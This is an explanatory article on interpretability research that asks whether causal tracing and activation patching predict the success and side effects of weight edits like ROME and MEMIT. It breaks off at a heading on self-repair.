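# How well localisation measures predict the side effects of editing a language model

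## Locating a behaviour in a language model and editing its weights

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training sets the model's weights, which often number in the billions, and the model learns many facts in the process. Localisation research tries to find which parts of the network a given fact or behaviour depends on. Model editing tries to change one such fact or behaviour by altering weights directly, without retraining the model or disturbing the rest of what it does. Since 2022, many researchers have combined the two by first locating a fact and then editing the weights there. A common expectation is that the fewer parts a fact depends on, the less an edit to those parts will change elsewhere. Several experiments now provide evidence on whether this is true.

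*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) follows the usual convention of writing a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in the city of Seattle", the subject is "the Space Needle", the relation is "is in the city of" and the object is "Seattle". Here, a model has this fact if it gives "Seattle" a high probability after the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

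### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token in the prompt the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers known as the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block, which carries information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) puts it, processes each token position independently. Both blocks read the running vector and add their output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

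$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that enters the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the same vector after the attention block has added its part. If one leaves aside some rescaling between blocks, the vector at the top of the stack is simply the token's starting vector plus everything that the blocks below have added. The model turns the last token's final vector into probabilities for the next token.

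This additive design makes localisation look feasible, because one can treat each block's output as a separate term in a sum. It also lets a later block cancel or outweigh an earlier block's output.

The MLP blocks matter most for facts. In its classical form, an MLP block computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ maps the running vector $h$ to a much longer list of numbers, the function $\sigma$ acts on each of them (for instance, by setting negative numbers to zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back. Barez and colleagues trace the idea of locating facts partly to a 2021 proposal that these blocks work like a memory of keys and values. A key is an input pattern that a weight matrix responds to, and the value is the output it writes for that pattern. In this view, a pattern that stands for the Space Needle produces a vector that raises the probability of "Seattle". But the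 same two matrices process every token the model reads, and nothing in the architecture reserves a weight for one fact.

### Activation patching

An activation is any intermediate vector that the network computes on the way to its answer. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with its value from another run, and measures how the output changes. With the running example, and with invented probabilities, it goes like this:

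1. Run the clean prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of", and save the activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.90.
2. Run a corrupted prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" is 0.10.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one MLP layer at the landmark's name with the output saved in step 1, and let all later layers compute as normal. The probability of "Seattle" is now 0.50.

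The corruption cost 0.80 of probability and the patch brought back 0.40, so the patch restored half of the loss:

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.5$$

Repeating step 3 for every layer and token position produces a map of scores. A localisation measure gives each component a score like these, which estimates how much a behaviour depends on that component. The best-known variant is causal tracing, which corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the subject words. The editing method ROME was based on it. Real drops in probability can be larger than the one in the invented example. In a Space Needle example from Hase and colleagues, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

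The parts of a model that activation patching finds depend on which prompts the experimenter compares. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching detects only the parts that handle the difference between the two prompts. Swapping one landmark for another reveals parts that handle the landmark. Swapping "city" for "country" reveals parts that select which attribute of the landmark to output. Neither swap reveals the parts that handle English grammar, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

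The direction of the patch also matters. Step 3 restored a clean activation into a corrupted run, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to recover the answer. Inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that these tests can disagree. Suppose component C produces the right answer only if it receives the right inputs from both A and B. Restoring A or B alone has no effect because the other is still corrupted, while restoring C recovers the answer, so the scores for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 1. Corrupting any one of the three breaks the answer, so the scores for that test are 1, 1 and 1. If C needs only one of A and B, the two sets of scores swap. The same model can therefore appear to locate an effect in one component or in three, depending on the direction of the patch.

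The toy circuit also shows how a high score can be misread. The activation restored at C already contains the results of everything that fed into C during the clean run. A high score therefore shows that the information passes through a location, but not that the weights there supplied it.

Other methods need no second prompt and replace an activation with zeros or with its average over many inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and can push a network into states it would never otherwise enter. Using an average keeps the model closer to its usual states, as using an activation from another prompt does, and removes only the information that varies between inputs.

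All these tests need a separate run for every component, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate from gradients, and according to *AtP* (2024) it scores every component with two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is less accurate because it assumes that the network responds linearly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the resulting error in GPT-2, so a few bad estimates could make an effect look more or less concentrated than it is. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents path patching as a formalism for claims about where a behaviour is located. Path patching lets a patch reach only one chosen later component, which separates a component's direct influence from its influence through other components.

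### Concentration

Concentration is the degree to which the total causal effect sits in few components. Here are two invented facts in a model with six layers, with each layer's score expressed as a share of the total:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked fact | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Spread fact | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

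The total is 1 in both rows, and layer 3 scores highest in both, so someone who edits wherever the score peaks would pick layer 3 each time. However, a fifth of the effect lies outside layer 3 for the peaked fact, compared with four fifths for the spread one.

Researchers have put a number on this in more than one way. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, use normalised entropy, which for $L$ layers with shares $p_\ell$ is

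$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p_\ell \ln p_\ell$$

This measure is 1 when every layer has an equal share and 0 when one layer has everything. Of the two invented facts, the peaked one scores 0.43 and the spread one just under 1. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality that is higher when shares are more concentrated. In that paper, one effect was far larger than all the others when the coefficient was above 0.6, and there was no real concentration when it was below 0.3. The peaked fact has a Gini coefficient of 0.69 and the spread fact 0.07.

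Some effects in real models are strongly peaked. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) traced how a model weighs sooner against later outcomes. An approximate method first flagged layers 21 to 35. Activation patching on 71 pairs of prompts then showed that two attention blocks and two MLP blocks accounted for most of the effect, while many other components each contributed a little. Each block still contains a very large number of weights, though, and a score per block doesn't show whether the behaviour uses all of them or only a small fraction.

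### Weight edits, their scope and their side effects

A weight edit is a lasting change to selected weights, meant to alter one fact or behaviour. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. If an editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Boston, the scope includes rephrasings of the original prompt ("Which city is home to the Space Needle?") and questions about logical consequences (the Space Needle is now in Massachusetts). A good edit has to change the answers to these as well as to the original prompt. Outputs on inputs outside the scope should stay the same, and any change in them is a side effect.

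Inputs near the boundary are the demanding ones. Pike Place Market is also in Seattle, and a prompt about it looks much like the edited prompt, yet it lies outside the scope. If the edited model moves the market to Boston as well, that is a side effect, and random trivia questions would never expose it. Mitchell and colleagues call such cases hard out-of-scope examples. They also concede that the correct scope can be unknown or ambiguous. (Did the Space Needle move, or was it always in Boston? The answer decides whether the 1962 World's Fair, for which Seattle built the tower, falls inside.)

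The number of edits also matters. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) cites several studies in which individual edits looked successful, but repeated or large-scale editing degraded earlier edits, disrupted wider knowledge or caused the model to collapse.

Unlearning, a task related to editing, removes knowledge from a trained model without replacing it. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) describes the goal as a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the data in question. Retraining from scratch without that data would achieve this, but it is usually too expensive for large models, so many practical methods adjust the existing model's weights and face the same problem of side effects as editing. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) defines unlearning as removing information selectively while keeping the model generally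 useful. *SoK* (2025) distinguishes removal from suppression, in which the knowledge remains in the model but no longer reaches the output, and holds that true removal often requires changing all of a model's weights. If that is right, updating only a few located weights may often suppress a fact without removing it.

### From a concentrated effect to a narrow edit

Hase and colleagues tested the expectation that localisation should guide editing, which they call a "reasonable assumption". *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes knowledge editing in general as resting on the idea that a specific behaviour sits in a small part of the weights. The argument is that if a fact depends on few components, changing those is enough to change the fact. All other weights can then stay as they are, so whatever depends on them also stays the same.

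The last step is the weak one because it assumes that the located components do little else, which no localisation measure for a single fact can show. A score of 0.80 at layer 3 means that the Space Needle fact depends heavily on that layer, but it doesn't measure how many other facts do. There is also reason to doubt the assumption, since individual neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues explain. Editing one layer affects other layers even if their weights stay fixed, because they take the running vector as input and the edited layer now adds something different to it.

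It helps to split the expectation into three questions, because each calls for a different comparison.

The *success question* is whether the causal effect at a place predicts that an edit there works. Answering it requires comparing scores with edit outcomes for each place and fact. Hase and colleagues point out that editing the located place and seeing the answer change doesn't show whether the edit works in proportion to the score, or whether an edit elsewhere would have worked as well or better. It might well have, because blocks only add to the running vector and one layer can override another.

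The *narrowness question* is whether concentration predicts that an edit has few side effects. Answering it requires a comparison across facts, to see whether edits to peaked facts have fewer side effects than edits to spread ones.

The *confinement question* is whether an edit confined to located weights does less damage than one confined to the same number of other weights. The number must match because an edit to fewer weights might do less harm simply because it is smaller. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, designed their experiments around this control. They scored every component, kept those above a threshold, and set the threshold so that the located sets and the randomly chosen set contained the same number of weights. They then trained only the weights in each set and checked for side effects on other facts and on a general knowledge exam. *Scalpel and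 Brush* likewise compares its edits with random edits of the same size.

A yes to one of these questions doesn't carry over to the others. An edit at the highest-scoring layer might reliably move the Space Needle to Boston and take Pike Place Market along every time, which would be success without narrowness. The other two can come apart just as easily. The table gives invented counts of wrong answers on 100 control questions after an edit, in two imaginary models:

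| | Peaked fact, located weights | Peaked fact, other weights | Spread fact, located weights | Spread fact, other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Model B | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

In model A, editing located weights always does less damage, but whether a fact is peaked doesn't help predict how much damage an edit does. In model B, peaked facts are safer to edit, and the choice of weights makes no difference. This could happen if, for example, peaked facts needed only a small change in the weights, wherever it was made.

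Counts of side effects are comparable only if the edits worked equally well. If a model still outputs "Seattle" as the Space Needle's location after an edit meant to change it, the edit may have no side effects simply because it changed very little in the model.

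## Causal tracing and the rank-one edit in GPT-2 XL

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, February 2022) tied localisation to editing. It introduced causal tracing to estimate where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers, recalls facts, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to edit the weights there. The edit was mainly a test of the localisation. If the MLP layers that tracing points to store facts, writing a new fact about a subject into one of them should change the model's answers about that subject across many wordings, without changing its answers about other subjects.

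### Tracing a thousand facts

Tracing needs facts that the model already has. Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 XL complete prompts and kept those where it named the correct object before any other capitalised word. They sampled 1,000 of these and put each through three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as normal, and the experimenter saves the running vector (the hidden state) at every token and layer.
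2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, meaning the vectors with which those tokens enter the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. The rest of the prompt stays intact, so the model can still read which relation the prompt is about, but has lost most of the information about the subject.
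3. In the restoration run, the subject is noisy again, but the experimenter overwrites the hidden state at one token and one layer with its clean value.

They repeated the corruption ten times per prompt with fresh noise. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and about 8.5 per cent in the corrupted run. They reported an average loss of 18.6 percentage points. The table shows how much of this loss each restoration recovered.

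| Restored activations | Place | Points regained | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

The late site, at the last token of the prompt, was expected because the model computes its prediction from that token. The new finding was the early site, at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where MLP outputs had about four times the effect of attention outputs.

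The MLP and attention figures come from restoring ten layers at a time, because restoring a single block's output generally had almost no effect. A score plotted at layer 17 is therefore the joint effect of layers 13 to 22, and can't show which of them mattered.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the effect of restoring a hidden state depends on the MLP blocks. They restored a state while holding the MLP outputs for that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of it. Restoring the low-layer states had evidently helped only because later MLP blocks could process them. Freezing the attention blocks instead did not cause this loss. These results are better evidence for the role of the middle MLP layers than the height of the peak is.

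Individual facts vary a good deal around these averages, though. With the window fixed at its best average position, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability of the correct answer to 15.0 per cent. When Meng and colleagues picked the best window separately for each fact, the average was 23.6 per cent, close to the clean value. Some of that gap comes from picking the maximum of several noisy numbers, but individual traces also show real differences. The decisive token was not always the last one in the subject's name. It was "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. In one low-confidence case, no part of the name stood out, and the prediction that the person played the piano seemed to come from the word "performing" in the prompt.

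From the averaged causal traces, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers receive a vector representing the subject and add stored properties of that subject to it, and that attention blocks in higher layers then copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, editing at the exact layer where a fact's effect peaks shouldn't matter much, as long as the edit is in a middle layer.

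### Writing one fact into one matrix

ROME changes a single matrix, the second of the two in an MLP block, which turns keys into values. Call it $W$. Suppose training has left it with a large set of keys, stacked as the columns of a matrix $K$, and the value that belongs to each key, stacked as the columns of $V$. A linear memory of this kind stores the pairs well if $WK$ is close to $V$. ROME assumes that training found the best fit in the least-squares sense, in which case $W$ satisfies

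$$W K K^\top = V K^\top .$$

The editor wants a new matrix $W'$ that gives one chosen key $k_*$ exactly the value $v_*$, and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert W'K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_* .$$

This is a textbook problem. Introducing a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

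$$W' K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top .$$

Subtracting the first equation from this one removes $V$, which nobody knows. With $C = KK^\top$, what remains is $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Because $C$ is symmetric, this becomes the ROME update:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top .$$

The constraint fixes $\Lambda$. Multiplying the update by $k_*$ and requiring the result to equal $v_*$ leads to

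$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*} .$$

The numerator is the target value $v_*$ minus the value the old matrix produces for $k_*$. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that the edited matrix maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$.

To see what $C$ does, suppose keys have only two entries and existing keys use the first more heavily, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If $k_* = (1, 1)$, then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, and the update responds four times as strongly to the second entry as to the first. Most of the change therefore falls on the entry that existing keys use less, but the output also changes somewhat for any other key that has a nonzero dot product with $C^{-1}k_*$.

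A rank-one update is the product of one column vector and one row vector. The matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL has about ten million entries, and a rank-one update generally changes nearly all of them a little. ROME confines the edit to this one matrix but does not single out the weights within it that belong to a fact.

Three quantities remain to be found before anyone can use the formula.

- **The covariance $C$.** Nobody has a list of the keys that training stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys that arose while the model read Wikipedia. They did this once and reused the result for every edit. Only the relative sizes in $C$ matter, because multiplying all of $C$ by a constant leaves the update unchanged.
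- **The key $k_*$.** This is the vector that enters $W$ at the last subject token. It varies with the words in front of the subject, so ROME averages it over 20 short random texts that end in the subject's name. Without these random openings, the overall editing score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.
- **The value $v_*$.** Gradient descent searches for an MLP output that makes the model produce the new object. The weights stay fixed during the search. A second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that a relocated tower remains a tower.

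Meng and colleagues applied the update at layer 18, near the centre of the layers where the averaged traces showed an MLP effect. Each edit took about two seconds.

The released code departed from this formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that it used the averaged key in some places and the key from the bare prompt in others. When the two differ, the denominator can become very small and the update enormous. On some facts, a single edit made the model collapse into repeating one word. Using the averaged key throughout prevented these collapses. It hardly changed the average results for separate edits to GPT-2 XL, where the original code scored 89.35 and the corrected version 89.18, so the error doesn't account for the good results of 2022. For the facts that had triggered collapses, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports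 that using averaged keys throughout left the edits largely ineffective on the bare prompt, and that adding a random opening at test time made them work.

### CounterFact and the first results

To test the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, each specifying one false fact to write into the model. They took facts and prompt templates from an existing collection, ParaRel, and replaced the true object with another object of the same relation. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. False facts are a harder test than true ones because the unedited model usually assigns them a low probability.

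Each edit comes with two paraphrase prompts (such as "Gazi University is headquartered in") and ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects with the same relation and the same true object. Meng and colleagues found these subjects by querying Wikidata. For Gazi University, they include a Turkish bank and a television channel, both based in Ankara. The team chose such close neighbours because their internal vectors probably resemble the edited subject's, so a linear edit is likely to affect them too. The older zsRE benchmark instead checks one randomly chosen unrelated fact. Every editor the team tried on it scored between 23 and 25 per cent, about the same as the unedited model, so the scores couldn't be used to distinguish careful edits from destructive ones.

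CounterFact has three main scores. Success is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the true one on the original prompt, and the paraphrase score is the same share on rephrasings. The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the true object remains more probable than the new one. The true object can lose much of its probability and still pass this test, and later work uses stricter ones. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single low score pulls it down.

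The comparison on GPT-2 XL used 7,500 records. Plain fine-tuning trains one MLP matrix on the new fact, and constrained fine-tuning also limits how far each weight may move. Knowledge Neurons uses a gradient score to pick a few neurons and changes the weights attached to them. Knowledge Editor and MEND each train a second network to predict the weight change.

| Editor | Success | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
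|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| Knowledge Editor | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

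ROME was the only editor that did well on all three measures: success, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores. It lowered the neighbourhood score by 2.7 points, while plain fine-tuning lowered it by almost 38. The version of MEND trained on CounterFact carried the new fact over to paraphrases as reliably as ROME did, but also to nearly every neighbour. On the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, ROME again had high success (99.9) and paraphrase (99.1) scores, with a neighbourhood score of 78.9, compared with 83.0 before editing.

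These numbers were impressive in 2022, and they showed that an edit to one matrix could be both effective and fairly narrow. They are much weaker evidence that tracing had found the right matrix, because ROME differs from fine-tuning in both algorithm and location, and the table can't separate the two. Meng and colleagues chose the layers for the fine-tuning baselines by searching for the best results. In GPT-2 XL, the search selected layer 1 for plain fine-tuning and layer 0 for the constrained version, both far below the traced peak, which suggests that the best layer to edit depends on the editing method.

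The generated text also showed a side effect on the edited subject itself, which the neighbourhood score does not measure. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, one continuation described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues called this "essence drift" and noted that it is hard to detect with numerical measures. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

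### Agreement between averages

Meng and colleagues connected tracing and editing more directly by applying ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL and plotting the average scores. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where paraphrase and neighbourhood scores both peaked in the middle layers. Edits at that token generalised best at layer 18, next to layer 17, where the MLP traces peaked.

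The sweep used the same algorithm and the same size of matrix at every layer, so it is a rough test of the confinement question. On average, writing a fact into a middle layer disturbed neighbouring facts less than writing it into another layer. But the sweep compared whole layers, and the same middle layers came out best for the whole sample of facts. It didn't compare the weights that tracing had located for a particular fact with other weights.

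They also edited the late site, by fine-tuning attention weights at layer 33. After an edit that put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model completed the original prompt with "Rome", but given the prompt "What is the Eiffel Tower?", it described a symbol of France. The model edited with ROME described a symbol of Rome. A high causal effect at a site was evidently not enough to make it a good place to edit, although the two edits again used different algorithms.

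Two average curves can peak at the same layer even if tracing is useless for predicting how any single edit will turn out. Here are invented numbers for three facts:

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Tracing effect, fact B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Tracing effect, fact C | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average tracing effect | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
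| Edit success, same for every fact | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Both averages are highest in the middle layer. But choosing the layer from each fact's own trace would mean editing fact A early and fact C late, and both edits would do worse than edits to the middle layer. Within the middle layer, the tracing effect ranges from 0.3 to 0.8, but success is the same throughout.

The 2022 study couldn't distinguish this situation from one in which tracing predicts the outcome fact by fact because, as Hase and colleagues observe, it averaged both the tracing results and the editing results across facts. Their own fact-by-fact analysis of GPT-J found almost no relation between the two. Meng and colleagues also didn't measure how concentrated each fact's tracing effect was, so they couldn't test whether edits left more neighbouring facts intact when the effect was concentrated than when it was spread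 out. The neighbourhood score of 75.4 is an average over both kinds of fact.

The peak in the editing results may also have a cause other than storage. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that ROME's success on the original prompt stays high across layers, while its success on rephrased prompts drops markedly in higher layers. The proposed explanation is that ROME ties the new value to one key vector, so if rewording the prompt shifts the subject's key at that layer, the edited matrix no longer receives the input it was adjusted for. If this is right, some layers are good places to edit because a subject's key stays stable there, whether or not the original fact is stored there.

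### Spreading the edit over several layers

ROME writes one fact at a time, and repeated use damages the model. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced a successor, MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once and spreads each over several layers. They used causal tracing to choose the layers. On 501 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly, they measured the average effect of restoring each hidden state at the last subject token, first normally and then with the MLP blocks at that token frozen. The two effects differed most in layers 3 to 8, so MEMIT edits those six layers.

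For each new fact, gradient descent first finds a hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model output the new object. The difference between this target and the current state is what the edit has to supply. Starting at layer 3, each MLP layer takes on an equal part of what is still missing: a sixth at layer 3, a fifth of the remainder at layer 4, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. The method recomputes the activations after each step, since a change in one layer alters what the later ones receive. The update to one layer is

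$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of all the new facts, the columns of $R$ are the additions to the output that those keys need at this layer, and $C_0$ is the estimated covariance of existing keys multiplied by a weight. A larger weight protects existing associations better and makes the new facts take hold less reliably. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points to this trade-off as the main difference between the two objectives: ROME forces the new key to produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT only minimises the error over new and old pairs together.

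After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had a success score of 98.9, a paraphrase score of 88.6 and a neighbourhood score of 73.7, compared with a neighbourhood score of 83.5 in the unedited model. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, fell to about 50 on all three, the score expected from choosing at random between the old and new object.

In the MEMIT experiments, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues also compared four sets of layers inside the region of high causal effect with one set of late layers outside it. Editing the late layers worked considerably worse, which the researchers took as confirmation of the causal analysis. This is again an agreement between averages, and only one set of layers represents everything outside the traced region. The comparison among the four sets inside the region is more relevant to side effects. Editing more layers improved the neighbourhood score as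 well as success, so changing more of the model did less damage to similar subjects, contrary to the intuition that changing fewer parts is safer. A likely reason is that each matrix then needs a smaller change, which is why the researchers had spread the update evenly.

Later work has found the early site in many other models, with exceptions. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found it in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model, but in models based on Qwen the strongest early effects were in attention blocks. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found both MLP and attention effects in Qwen2.5-7B, with the MLP effect larger. They also traced diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and found the same MLP site, but weaker and more spread out. The layers where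 MEMIT worked best overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them.

Other work still uses causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) traced six current models with 100 CounterFact prompts and, in each model, edited the run of consecutive layers with the largest total effect. It interprets one of the results as a sign of "highly localized factual storage, favorable for precise editing". This assumes that a more concentrated tracing effect means an edit will have fewer side effects, which neither of the 2022 studies had tested.

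## How the tracing settings change where an effect appears

A concentrated tracing effect can predict an edit's side effects only if the concentration comes from the fact and the model rather than from the tracing settings. To trace a fact, an experimenter must choose how to corrupt the prompt, how to score the answer and how many layers to restore at once. Each choice can move the effect's peak or flatten it. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda varied these choices one at a time.

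### Noise or swapped words

Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of similar prompts with the same length but different answers. They corrupted each subject in two ways: by adding noise, as the 2022 study did, and by replacing it with the other prompt's subject (for example, replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum). They then restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16, close to where ROME makes its edit, when they used noise, but hardly peaked at all when they swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

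Adding noise doesn't always produce the sharper peak. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as adding noise did, and for multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same results. So no fixed correction can convert one method's results into the other's.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that did not occur in training. Their evidence comes from a task in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found three attention heads (parallel units within an attention block) that copy the answer from the prompt. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". With noise added to the second "John", they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention recovered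 the whole effect when the corruption was a swapped name, but only about half of it (0.49) when it was noise. A component can therefore score low under noise because the parts that use its output no longer work normally. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that peaks found with noise are false.

The result also depends on which words the experimenter corrupts. Experimenters found all three copying heads with almost every method when they changed the first "John" and "Mary", but missed most of them when they changed the second "John".

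### Probabilities or logits

Before a model outputs probabilities, it gives every token a raw score, called a logit. Many researchers measure a patch by the logit difference, meaning the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. For facts in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

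| Corruption | Measured in probability | Measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token of the subject's name has the largest effect when tracing swaps in another subject and measures probabilities, but the middle tokens together have a larger effect when it adds noise and measures logit differences. ROME and MEMIT both make their edits at the last token, so the choice of score affects how strongly tracing supports editing there.

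Measuring an effect in probabilities can make it look more concentrated than measuring it in logits. Suppose only two answers are possible, and in the corrupted run the right answer is 4 logits behind the wrong one, which gives it a probability of 0.02. A patch that recovers 2 logits raises that probability to 0.12, and a patch that recovers all 4 raises it to 0.50. The second patch recovers twice as many logits as the first but increases the probability almost five times as much.

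Measuring effects by probability also makes it harder to detect components that work against the right answer. In the task with the two names, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 after the swap, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. Zhang and Nanda missed one of two known harmful heads for this reason. A third score, used in an earlier study of arithmetic, divides by the probability in the corrupted run. That probability is often tiny after a swap, so the peaks are extremely sharp.

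### Windows of layers

The 2022 tracing results for MLP layers came from restoring ten layers at a time. When Zhang and Nanda restored single layers in GPT-2 XL, using noise and probabilities as in the original study, they found only a weak peak at layer 15. Restoring a window of layers jointly gave a higher peak than restoring the same layers one by one and adding up the effects. The joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed one for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. One possible reason is that restoring a window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers. Another is that several layers together perform a computation that none of them can perform alone.

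Windows also create peaks in the wrong place near the ends of the model. In the appendix to their study of GPT-J, which has 28 layers, Hase and colleagues explain that a window of ten layers has to be cut short there. The score for "layer 1" comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, and the score for "layer 5" from restoring layers 1 to 10. Suppose layer 1 contributes 0.30, every other layer contributes 0.01, and the contributions add up. The score is 0.34 at layer 1 and 0.39 at layer 5, so the trace peaks at layer 5 even though layer 1 contributes most of the effect. Over many facts, such peaks cluster at layer 5 and, for the same reason, at layer 24. When Hase and colleagues used smaller windows, these clusters moved outwards to layers 1 and 28.

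The tracing window also distorts measures of concentration. If one middle layer of GPT-J carried a whole effect, a window of five would give five neighbouring layers the same score, and the normalised entropy would be 0.48 instead of 0. Hase and colleagues used a window of five and counted a fact's effect as concentrated if, apart from the top layer, no more than three layers reached half of the maximum. Of 652 facts, 74 qualified. An effect that sat entirely in one middle layer would fail this test, because four other layers would tie with the top one. A single-layer effect would pass only if it were in the first two or last two layers. The 74 facts may therefore include some that qualified only because their effects were near the first or last layer, and leave out some that depend on a single middle layer.

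### Self-repair

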